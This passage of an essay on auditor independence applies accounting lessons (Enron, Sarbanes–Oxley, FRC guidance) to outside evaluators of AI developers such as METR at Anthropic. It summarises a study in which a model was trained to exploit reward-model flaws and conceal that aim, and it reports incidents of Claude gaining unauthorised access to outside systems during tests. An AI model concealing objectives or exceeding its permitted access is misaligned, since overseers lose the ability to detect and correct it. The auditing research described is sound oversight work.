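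A developer that hires its own auditor can limit the audit to a recount, which would still show a majority for the rule, so the developer may not need the auditor to falsify anything. A recount is also cheap. Reading a random sample of 1,000 responses at two minutes each takes about 33 hours and usually gives a result within three percentage points of a full count. Finding out whether the assistant moved 1,200 respondents from opposition to support would cost far more, because the auditor would have to search usage records and interview people. If a pool or regulator appoints the auditor, it should therefore also set the scope and base the fee on the cost of that larger investigation.

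## Limiting the auditor's other business and ties with the developer

An auditor whose fee comes from a pool can still want other things from the developer, such as a consulting contract, a research grant or a job. An auditor may also go easy on the developer's staff simply because they are friends. Accountants have long dealt with such ties, and many of their current rules date from the collapse of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

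### How Andersen lost its independence at Enron

Enron, an energy company in Houston, hid debts and losses in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very important client for the Houston office and for David Duncan, the partner who led the audit. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron because of its risky accounting, and they decided to keep it. According to an email about the meeting, Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year.

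About 100 Andersen people worked on the account, many of them in Enron's own building. Enron had hired some of its finance staff from Andersen, including its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey. Causey was a friend of Duncan, who audited his work. For several years in the 1990s, Andersen also did internal audit work for Enron, so its auditors were relying on controls that their colleagues had helped run.

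Some people at Andersen saw the problems, so in DeAngelo's terms the firm found the fault but didn't report it. Carl Bass, one of the technical specialists who advised the firm's audit teams on difficult questions, objected to how Enron accounted for several of its deals. The Houston team overruled him, and some of its memos recorded him as agreeing with accounting he had opposed. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron's business.

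On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began asking questions. A week later Andersen's Houston staff started shredding documents and deleting emails. They stopped on November 9, just after the SEC sent a subpoena. Enron went bankrupt in December. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice in March 2002, and many clients left before the trial started. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies.

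In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong, or that it had a particular official proceeding in mind when it told staff to destroy documents. The ruling came almost three years too late to save the firm. It did not address the quality of the audits, since the charge concerned only the documents.

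Enron, often cited as the reason to stop auditors from selling consulting, supports such a ban only in part. A ban would have removed about half of what Enron paid Andersen, but Andersen would still have had $25 million a year to lose, a large team in Enron's building and a friend of its lead partner keeping Enron's books. The case for a ban is clearest for the internal audit work, because there Andersen was in effect checking itself.

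Andersen also had close ties to its client in an earlier audit failure. Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, overstated its profits by about $1.7 billion in the 1990s. Until 1997, every chief financial officer and chief accounting officer in its history as a public company had previously worked as an auditor at Andersen. Neither case shows how often such ties do harm, because the many companies that hire from their auditors and publish honest accounts get little attention.

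### Bias without dishonesty

Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that deliberate corruption, of the kind shredding suggests, explains only a small part of what goes wrong in audits. They call the more common process moral seduction, in which the auditor never decides to lie. An auditor who would like the client to be right accepts a doubtful figure with less scrutiny than they would give an unwelcome one. The next year, that figure is the precedent, and the auditor accepts a slightly worse one.

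*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students read identical information about a fictional company that was up for sale. The researchers gave each student the role of buyer, seller, buyer's auditor or seller's auditor. Afterwards the students privately estimated what impartial experts would say the company was worth, and earned more for being accurate. The sellers' auditors' estimates averaged about 30% higher than those of the buyers' auditors. The auditors had nothing to gain by then from favouring their clients, so they apparently believed their own figures.

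The article also reports that 139 professional auditors showed the same tendency when they only imagined a client. They judged five ambiguous accounting problems, and those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

It seems to matter whether people learn which side they are on before or after they see the evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995) had pairs of students bargain over a lawsuit about a road accident. Of the pairs who knew their sides before reading the case file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterward. Knowing their side had apparently changed how the students read the evidence.

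These experiments used small stakes and lasted about an hour, while real audit firms have reviewers, manuals and colleagues that may correct a biased judgment. In an experiment by the accounting researcher Ronald King (2002), the bias disappeared when participants playing auditors belonged to a group that pressured its members to follow its norms. But Andersen's specialists were supposed to apply that kind of pressure, and the Houston team ignored them.

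Unconscious bias is a particular danger in the invented case because so many of the responses are ambiguous. An auditor who likes the developer's staff could honestly classify many of them as support, as the developer's tool did. Fines would do little to prevent this, because an auditor who believes the report sees no risk in signing it. It would help more if the auditor classified a sample of responses before hearing the 62% figure or meeting the people who produced it.

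### The rules after Enron

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed in the United States in response to Enron and similar scandals, created an oversight board for auditors and set separate rules on consulting, long relationships and job moves. An audit firm may not sell an audit client bookkeeping, the design of financial information systems, valuations, internal auditing, management services or legal services. It may sell tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of board members, approves. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must hand over to others after five years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

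The European Union went further in 2014 by requiring banks, insurers and listed companies to change their audit firm, not just the partner, after 10 years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The EU also capped income from permitted consulting at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, has told the four largest firms to run their audit practices separately from the rest of their business, so that audit partners don't share in profits from consulting.

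Researchers have had trouble finding the harm that the consulting bans were meant to prevent. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 American companies in financial distress and found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a company might not survive. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that had to correct their accounts with similar ones that didn't, and found no consistent link with fees for systems design or internal auditing, two of the services Congress had just banned. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had to correct their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditor knew them better. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) did find more signs of manipulated earnings where consulting fees were high, but Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) disputed how that study measured those signs.

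The negative results are a good argument against assuming that every consulting contract corrupts an audit. They are weaker evidence that ties in general are harmless, because every auditor in these studies was already taking an audit fee from the client. If that fee and years of working together are enough to bias an auditor, a consulting fee may add too little bias for a statistical study to detect. The bans also protect independence in appearance, since few investors would trust an auditor who earned more from advising the managers than from checking them, even if studies found that such audits were no worse on average.

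The evidence on job moves is less reassuring. Menon and Williams (2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm among their officers or directors reported larger unexplained accruals, which are accounting adjustments that managers can use to shift profit between years. This doesn't prove that the ties caused the larger accruals, because companies that hire former partners of their audit firm may differ in other ways.

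Compulsory changes of auditor can both weaken and improve audits. Italy required companies to change audit firms long before the EU did, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than later, presumably because the new firm was still learning about the client. Changing only the partner seems to work better. Using Chinese data, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors made more corrections to companies' accounts in a partner's last year before a compulsory handover, when the partner knew someone else would soon read the files, and in the successor's first year.

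A successor may also notice ties that the previous auditor overlooked. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes a British case in which a new auditor starting work discovered that its predecessor had breached the Financial Reporting Council's ethical rules. The regulator fined the earlier firm £690,625, reduced from £1.25 million because the firm had reported itself, admitted the breaches and settled early. The partner in charge paid £38,675.

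### The FRC's warning about AI insights

AI has given auditors a new service to sell, because a firm that runs AI tools over a client's records will often notice things unrelated to the accounts, such as slow deliveries or wasted spending, that the client's managers may want to know about. On November 16, 2026, the FRC published guidance on sharing such insights and on giving clients access to the tools. According to Umesh (2026), in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*, auditors had asked for help applying the existing ethical standard to cases that often involved technology.

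*FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) lists four threats to auditors' independence. A management threat arises when sharing insights amounts to helping run the company, and a self-review threat when the auditor later has to check something its own advice produced. A self-interest threat arises when the auditor hopes to win more business, and a familiarity threat when it gets too close to the managers. The FRC is particularly concerned about insights from technology that the client lacks, because the auditor may appear to be demonstrating the technology as a "basis for winning future work". *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) sums this up as a warning not to overhype AI to sell additional services.

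The guidance doesn't add duties or ban anything. Auditors can still report control weaknesses and other findings that auditing standards require, and they don't have to write a formal assessment of every insight. For other insights, the FRC's test is how the situation would look to an objective, reasonable and informed outsider. Wraight notes that such an outsider might think an auditor was too close to management if it regularly offered insights on subjects unrelated to the audit.

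The same thing could easily happen in the invented case. Suppose the auditor builds a better tool for sorting the 20,000 responses, and the developer asks to use it for the next consultation. If the auditor agrees, it gains the developer as a customer, and next year it will audit a summary its own tool produced. It could avoid both problems by publishing the tool's method for anyone to use and declining to run the tool for the developer.

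### Ties between AI developers and their evaluators

Shares are the easiest tie to deal with, because most people can sell them. An auditor who holds shares in the developer loses money if a critical audit hurts the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for evaluators, which includes holding no equity in the company. Former employees are the difficult cases, because shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

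Many people with the skills to audit an AI developer work at universities or nonprofits, where the developer may fund them through research grants. The best evidence on how such funding affects research comes from medicine. A Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017) found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than others to reach conclusions favourable to the product, and standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. An AI researcher who hopes the developer will renew a grant is in a similar position to an auditor who hopes for another contract.

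Free model access is harder to judge, since an auditor can't examine a model without access to it. But the auditor may also use the same account for other research, which could otherwise cost thousands of dollars a month, and the developer can withdraw the access at any time. A reasonable rule is that the developer provides whatever access the audit requires and the auditor pays the public price for any other use.

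Staff move between developers and evaluators. Someone who leaves a developer to audit it may examine their own work, and an auditor who hopes to join the developer has a reason to please it. Suppose a member of the audit team earns $150,000 a year and could earn $450,000 at the developer. If a friendly report raised the chance of a job there from 5% to 10%, and such jobs last three years, the report would be worth 0.05 × $300,000 × 3 = $45,000 in expected extra pay. That is more than the $40,000 at which lying becomes profitable when a pool appoints the auditor and nobody checks.

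Brundage and colleagues call for cooling-off periods in both directions and mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. California adopted part of this in a September 2026 law on AI auditors. The law's main rules apply from 2029. It forbids audits by anyone with an interest or relationship, other than a reasonable audit fee, that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not evaluate systems they materially helped to design or run. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

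The law does less to stop auditors from later working for the developer. An earlier draft would have barred them from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, but legislators dropped this and kept only a ban on seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there during the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply to the developer a few days later. The law also covers only audits of controls needed to comply with state law, so a voluntary audit of a consultation would probably fall outside it.

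Friendships are the hardest tie to regulate, and they are common in AI. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' rules would probably require METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic, because an accountant who had dated or lived with someone at the client would generally have a conflict of interest.

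American regulators enforce such rules. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two audits. In one, a partner had spent more than $100,000 on travel and entertainment with the client's finance chief and his family. In the other, a partner was in a romantic relationship with the client's chief accounting officer. Belonging to the same professional circle is a much weaker tie than either of these, and METR disclosed it voluntarily. A rule that excluded everyone in the circle might also leave few auditors who understand how the models work.

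### Embedding evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed bringing outside evaluators closer to AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on each leading company to give a team of these evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the processes used to train them. Amodei compared them with bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee, and committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for other companies.

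*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes internal overseers, who have a job or contract with the company, from external ones, who have neither but may also have no direct access. The paper warns that a company can distort even a hired consultant's work by controlling how it is published. Embedded evaluators would be unusual in having an insider's access while trying to keep an outsider's independence.

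Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, thinks auditors who work inside the company will lose their independence. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes her calling the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which auditors absorb the company's outlook through daily contact. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, made the same point. Auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks, and then find it difficult to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Andersen's audit team, which worked in Enron's building, fits this description well.

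The reply is that outsiders don't learn enough to judge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators inside a company can watch a model take shape during training, follow the decisions that govern it and talk directly to employees, and so notice problems the company has missed. Chiodo partly agrees. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. So he objects to auditors settling in at a company, but he wouldn't want them to work from files alone.

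The case for auditing value-setting from inside the developer is fairly strong. An auditor who arrives a year after the invented consultation may find that the usage records are gone and the staff can't remember why they trusted the summary. An evaluator working there at the time could have asked for the records before anyone deleted them and, before the staff adopted the rule, asked who had checked the 62% figure.

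Amodei's banking precedent supports both sides. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) found that American banks which received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans and grew no more slowly than similar banks. But when the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim in 2009 why its supervisors had missed the coming crisis, he reported that they deferred to the banks and worried about losing access to information if they were too critical. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." These supervisors were public employees with legal powers, which embedded AI evaluators currently lack. Nolan (2026) describes the evaluators' new access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

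Soon after the essay, on September 18, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting company, would evaluate its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude, with training on it for about 30,000 Accenture staff. An evaluator that earns money from installing a product has a reason to want it to look safe, and under rules like those for accountants, this would be the first conflict to resolve.

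METR's team started in October, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, and by mid-October it was in early talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face. It signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about how independent the field is. By November, Amodei wanted legislation to include embedded evaluators (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

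METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early result showing that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. The assessment covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not how the company chooses Claude's values. A few weeks is also too short to test the charge of cultural capture, since friendships and habits build up over years.

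A developer could get most of the benefit of embedding with less risk by separating the people who gather evidence from those who judge it. The embedded team would collect records and interview staff, and a second team that had never met the staff would decide what the evidence meant. The Federal Reserve did something similar after the 2008 financial crisis, when it gave a committee covering all the largest banks more say over the conclusions of the teams at each bank. The second team could still only judge what the first passed on, so the embedded team's members should also change every year or two.

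### Disclosures and cut-offs for the invented case

Disclosure is the mildest way to deal with a tie, and it can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. They suggested about $20 on average if they kept this secret, and about $24 if they had to disclose it. Perhaps they felt that a warning gave them licence to exaggerate. The people guessing allowed for the conflict, but not enough. Auditors should therefore disclose their ties to whoever appoints them, who can turn a candidate down, as well as in the published report.

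The list for the invented consultation could look like this. It applies to everyone on the audit team, and its rules on services and grants also apply to the firm or institute they work for.

| Tie | What to disclose | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares or options in the developer | Holdings of the auditor, their partner and dependent children | None, except through diversified funds |
| Consulting and other services | All work for the developer in the past three years, and any offers | None from two years before the audit to one year after |
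| Research grants | Grants from the developer in the past three years, and pending applications | None to a team member in the past two years; under 5% of the institute's budget |
| Free model access | Accounts and credits, with their public price | Only what the audit needs, ending when it ends |
| Past jobs at the developer | Dates and duties | None in the past two years; a permanent bar for anyone who worked on this consultation or its summary tool |
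| Future jobs at the developer | Applications and approaches from recruiters | No talks during the audit; no job for one year after it, or two for the lead auditor |
| Family and friends | Relatives, partners, housemates and close friends who work there | No partner, close relative or housemate; no close friend who worked on the consultation |
| Shared offices | Any workplace shared with the developer's staff | None, apart from up to three months at a time on site for the audit |
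| Repeated audits | Earlier audits of the same developer | A new lead auditor after three years |

The one-year limits follow American practice, which also bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave, from taking a job with a bank they recently supervised. No study shows that two years would work better than one, and the longer periods reflect a judgment that AI jobs pay unusually well. The 5% limit on grants is also a judgment. It allows a large university with one small grant from the developer to take part, but excludes an institute that would have to lay off staff if the developer stopped funding it.

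Rules this strict will exclude some of the people who know the developer's systems best, but the auditor can still interview them. An engineer who built the summary tool and left the developer six months ago is the right person to explain why it counted so many unclear responses as support, as long as someone else decides whether the explanation is good enough.

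## Securing access to records and the right to publish

An auditor with no financial or personal ties to the developer can still publish a misleading report, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and often helps decide what the audit covers, when it ends and what the public may read. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see.

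### How a developer can steer an honest auditor

In the invented case, all 1,300 of the summary tool's mistakes are among the 4,000 mixed or unclear responses. Suppose the developer gives the auditor only the 16,000 clear responses, perhaps because it sincerely believes that nobody could check the rest. The auditor would find no mistakes, but would find about 65 in a random sample of 1,000 from all 20,000 responses.

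A developer can also narrow an audit without refusing anything, by setting a short deadline. In two weeks, auditors can recount a sample but can't find out how the assistant influenced the people who answered. Delivering records slowly has a similar effect, especially if the developer deletes conversation logs after 30 days.

Records can also go missing by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR, an outside organisation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found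 no other case as serious. An auditor who had accepted the July results would have worked from an incomplete set of records that the company believed to be complete.

Control over publication matters even when every investigator is honest. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues showed this in 2008 with 74 antidepressant trials that manufacturers had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency saw all the trials and judged 51% of them positive. Of the trials published in medical journals, 94% appeared positive, mostly because the less favourable trials had gone unpublished or had been published with a more flattering emphasis.

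HireVue sold software that scored job applicants' recorded interviews, and it hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit the software. In January 2021, HireVue announced that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. But the audit covered only one use of the software, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to agree not to share it. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read it and argued that it didn't support so broad a claim, partly because it hadn't examined HireVue's facial analysis, which critics had attacked. He objected mainly to how the company used the audit, not to the auditor's honesty.

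DeAngelo's formula for audit quality can account for these pressures by adding two factors: the chance that the auditor gets the relevant records and the chance that a critical finding is published. If an auditor finds 80% of the faults that the records would reveal and reports them all, but gets the records in 70% of cases and 70% of critical findings are published, quality is 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.39. This is about as low as the quality for the auditor who had full access but hid half of the faults found.

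### What METR could see and say at Anthropic

METR's work with AI companies shows that the terms of access can vary widely. METR ran its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says these tests should not be called audits, because the testers had no right to tell outsiders what they found and not enough access for a proper evaluation.

By early 2026 METR could publish, but participation was still voluntary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned the redactions only when it thought they mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

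In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Some of that evidence came from an internal survey, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The error was small, but it was the same type of mistake as the invented consultation, and a reader who had only the summary could not have caught it.

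METR published two further sets of findings in the autumn, under different terms. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on October 20. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

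The review was fairly critical. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed. Anthropic allowed all this to appear, which counts in its favour. If the review had been glowing, though, readers would have had to wonder whether the veto had influenced it.

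The second, METR's November 5 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, drew on far more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

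Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models themselves. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

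Anthropic could no longer veto the whole document, but it could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. Most of METR's best evidence is missing from the public version, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that readers now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

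The estimate from benchmark scores is public and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method of analysis. Someone who favours the lower end can argue from the published analysis, but can't examine the other evidence that persuaded most of METR's team to settle on a figure near two. METR's conclusion may well be right, and its reputation is a reason to take it seriously, but outsiders can't fully test it.

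In its companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it gave a different impression from the private one, and an auditor who had read only the public version couldn't have noticed the difference.

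Anthropic also changed the scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change, so readers at least know the question is open. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor who takes no fee may still want that access, much as a paid auditor wants another contract.

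### Whether the reasons for redaction apply to values

Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. In its October announcement about evaluators, it had given two broader reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same commercial grounds.

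These reasons are serious, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could help people speed it up. But Anthropic alone decided which passages the reasons applied to, and it had an interest in the answer. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it.

Critics differ over whether the bargain was worth it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get a report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, is less comfortable with relying on an evaluator's verdict. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argues that researchers have no settled way of measuring whether powerful AI systems might escape human control. Cotra therefore considers talk of auditing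 and verification premature, and thinks evidence should be open so that other people can develop standards.

Cotra's argument applies at least as strongly to values, since competent readers will disagree about what some of the 20,000 responses mean. Anthropic's commercial argument applies much less, because a rival couldn't train a better model by reading why the developer adopted a rule on raising ethical concerns, or how many people opposed it. The developer would still need to redact some material to protect respondents' privacy, and perhaps to hide weaknesses in the model's safeguards. But a developer withholding most of the evidence about a public consultation would need a much better explanation than Anthropic needed in November.

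### Searching a model for a hidden objective

An AI may also have values that no document mentions, and finding them can require access to the model itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find such values. The researchers planted an objective in a model and asked four teams to investigate it.

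The planted objective concerned reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of these flaws and, finally, to conceal this. The model also began to exploit flaws it had read about but never been trained to exploit, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just separate habits.

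The teams weren't told what the objective was and had up to three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and its training data, and all three discovered the objective. They questioned the model in unusual ways, searched the data, and used an interpretability tool that breaks the model's internal activity into parts that people can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not discover the objective.

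This is encouraging for auditors with deep access, but the comparison is weak evidence about how much access matters, because only one team lacked it and that team may have been less lucky or less skilled. The successful teams received both weights and data, so their success doesn't show which they needed more. The task was also probably easier than a real audit in one respect, because the training data contained documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit. An unintended value may instead come from thousands of slightly slanted examples, none of which looks suspicious.

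In the invented case, the experiment mainly gives the auditor a reason to demand the training examples that the present model wrote and ranked. Anyone can read the new rule in the value document, but the examples might teach the assistant something beyond it, such as raising some ethical concerns much more often than others. Talking to the finished assistant might reveal that pattern, but the auditor would have to look at the data to find out where it came from.

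### AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

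AAL-1 matches best practice at the time of the proposal, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for the most advanced AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company as well as honest mistakes.

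METR's October review, based on a single internal document, would presumably rank low on this scale. The November assessment had the depth of access expected at AAL-2, but it covered a narrow question and the company could decline requests. In the invented case, recounting responses from a file the developer had prepared would be a low-level audit. In a higher-level audit, the auditor would compare the file with the original submissions and interview the staff who used the summary. An auditor aiming for AAL-4 would have to consider whether the developer had invented some of the responses.

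The proposal also includes safeguards against the kinds of steering described above. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and criteria, instead of checking the company's, and could adjust the scope as problems emerged. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Particularly sensitive material could go to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator received the full one. Each report would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they changed, which for a value document could be at the next revision.

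Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR, so they may gain from more auditing. They also know better than most people how companies limit evaluators' work. A practical weakness is that readers can tell from a high level how thoroughly the auditor checked, but not whether the auditor asked the right question or only did a recount.

### The records behind the 62%

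The auditor of the invented consultation should agree with the developer on a list of records before the consultation opens, because some records will exist only if the developer decides to keep them.

| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Who was invited, through which channels, and who answered | Whether some groups, such as heavy users of the assistant, had a better chance of being heard |
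| All raw responses with their dates, including any the developer discarded as spam or duplicates | Whether the count is right and the exclusions were fair |
| The assistant's version and instructions during the consultation, and records of its use for writing responses | Whether it pushed many people in the same direction |
| The summary tool's model version, settings and instructions, with the results of every run | Whether the same input gives the same result, and whether staff chose among several results |
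| Rejected drafts of the summary | What staff removed or softened, and who asked for it |
| The reasons for each change to the value document, and for each proposal turned down | Whether the consultation affected the decision at all |
| Training examples and rankings made from the revised document | Whether the next model learns the rule as written |

Auditors need the results of every run because staff could otherwise report only the most favorable one, as issuers can when they shop for ratings. Suppose staff tried five versions of the tool's instructions, got support of 55%, 57%, 58%, 60% and 62%, and put only the last figure in the summary. An auditor who received only the final instructions could repeat the run, get 62% again and see nothing wrong.

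The reasons for a change are the easiest part of the record to fake, since staff can write them afterwards. The developer should record each reason when it makes the change, with a date and a name. Emails and meeting notes from the same week would help the auditor check the stated reason.

Records of the assistant's use raise a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots private things and few would expect answering a consultation to let an auditor read their conversations. The response form could ask people whether they had used an AI assistant, which one, and whether the auditor may look at that conversation. For everyone else, the auditor could run an agreed search inside the developer's systems and take away only totals. People who agree to share may differ from those who don't, so the results would be a rough estimate of the assistant's influence rather than the exact 1,200.

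### Terms for the contract

Access to these records is of little use if the developer can later withdraw it or block the auditor from publishing what they find. The contract should include at least the following terms.

- The scope and the list of records are fixed before the consultation starts, and the developer keeps the records until the audit is over. The auditor may widen the scope if the evidence calls for it. If the developer narrows it, the auditor reports what was dropped and when, as METR did with the check on computing power.
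- The deadline runs from the day the last record arrives, so that delay by the developer doesn't shorten the audit.
- The developer may request redactions only for reasons listed in the contract, such as respondents' privacy, a specific security weakness or a trade secret. The published report marks each redaction and gives the reason.
- A third party reads the full text and decides whether each redaction fits its stated reason. Whoever appoints the auditor also appoints this person.
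- The auditor may publish any refusal to provide a record or an interview, along with what the refusal prevented the auditor from checking.
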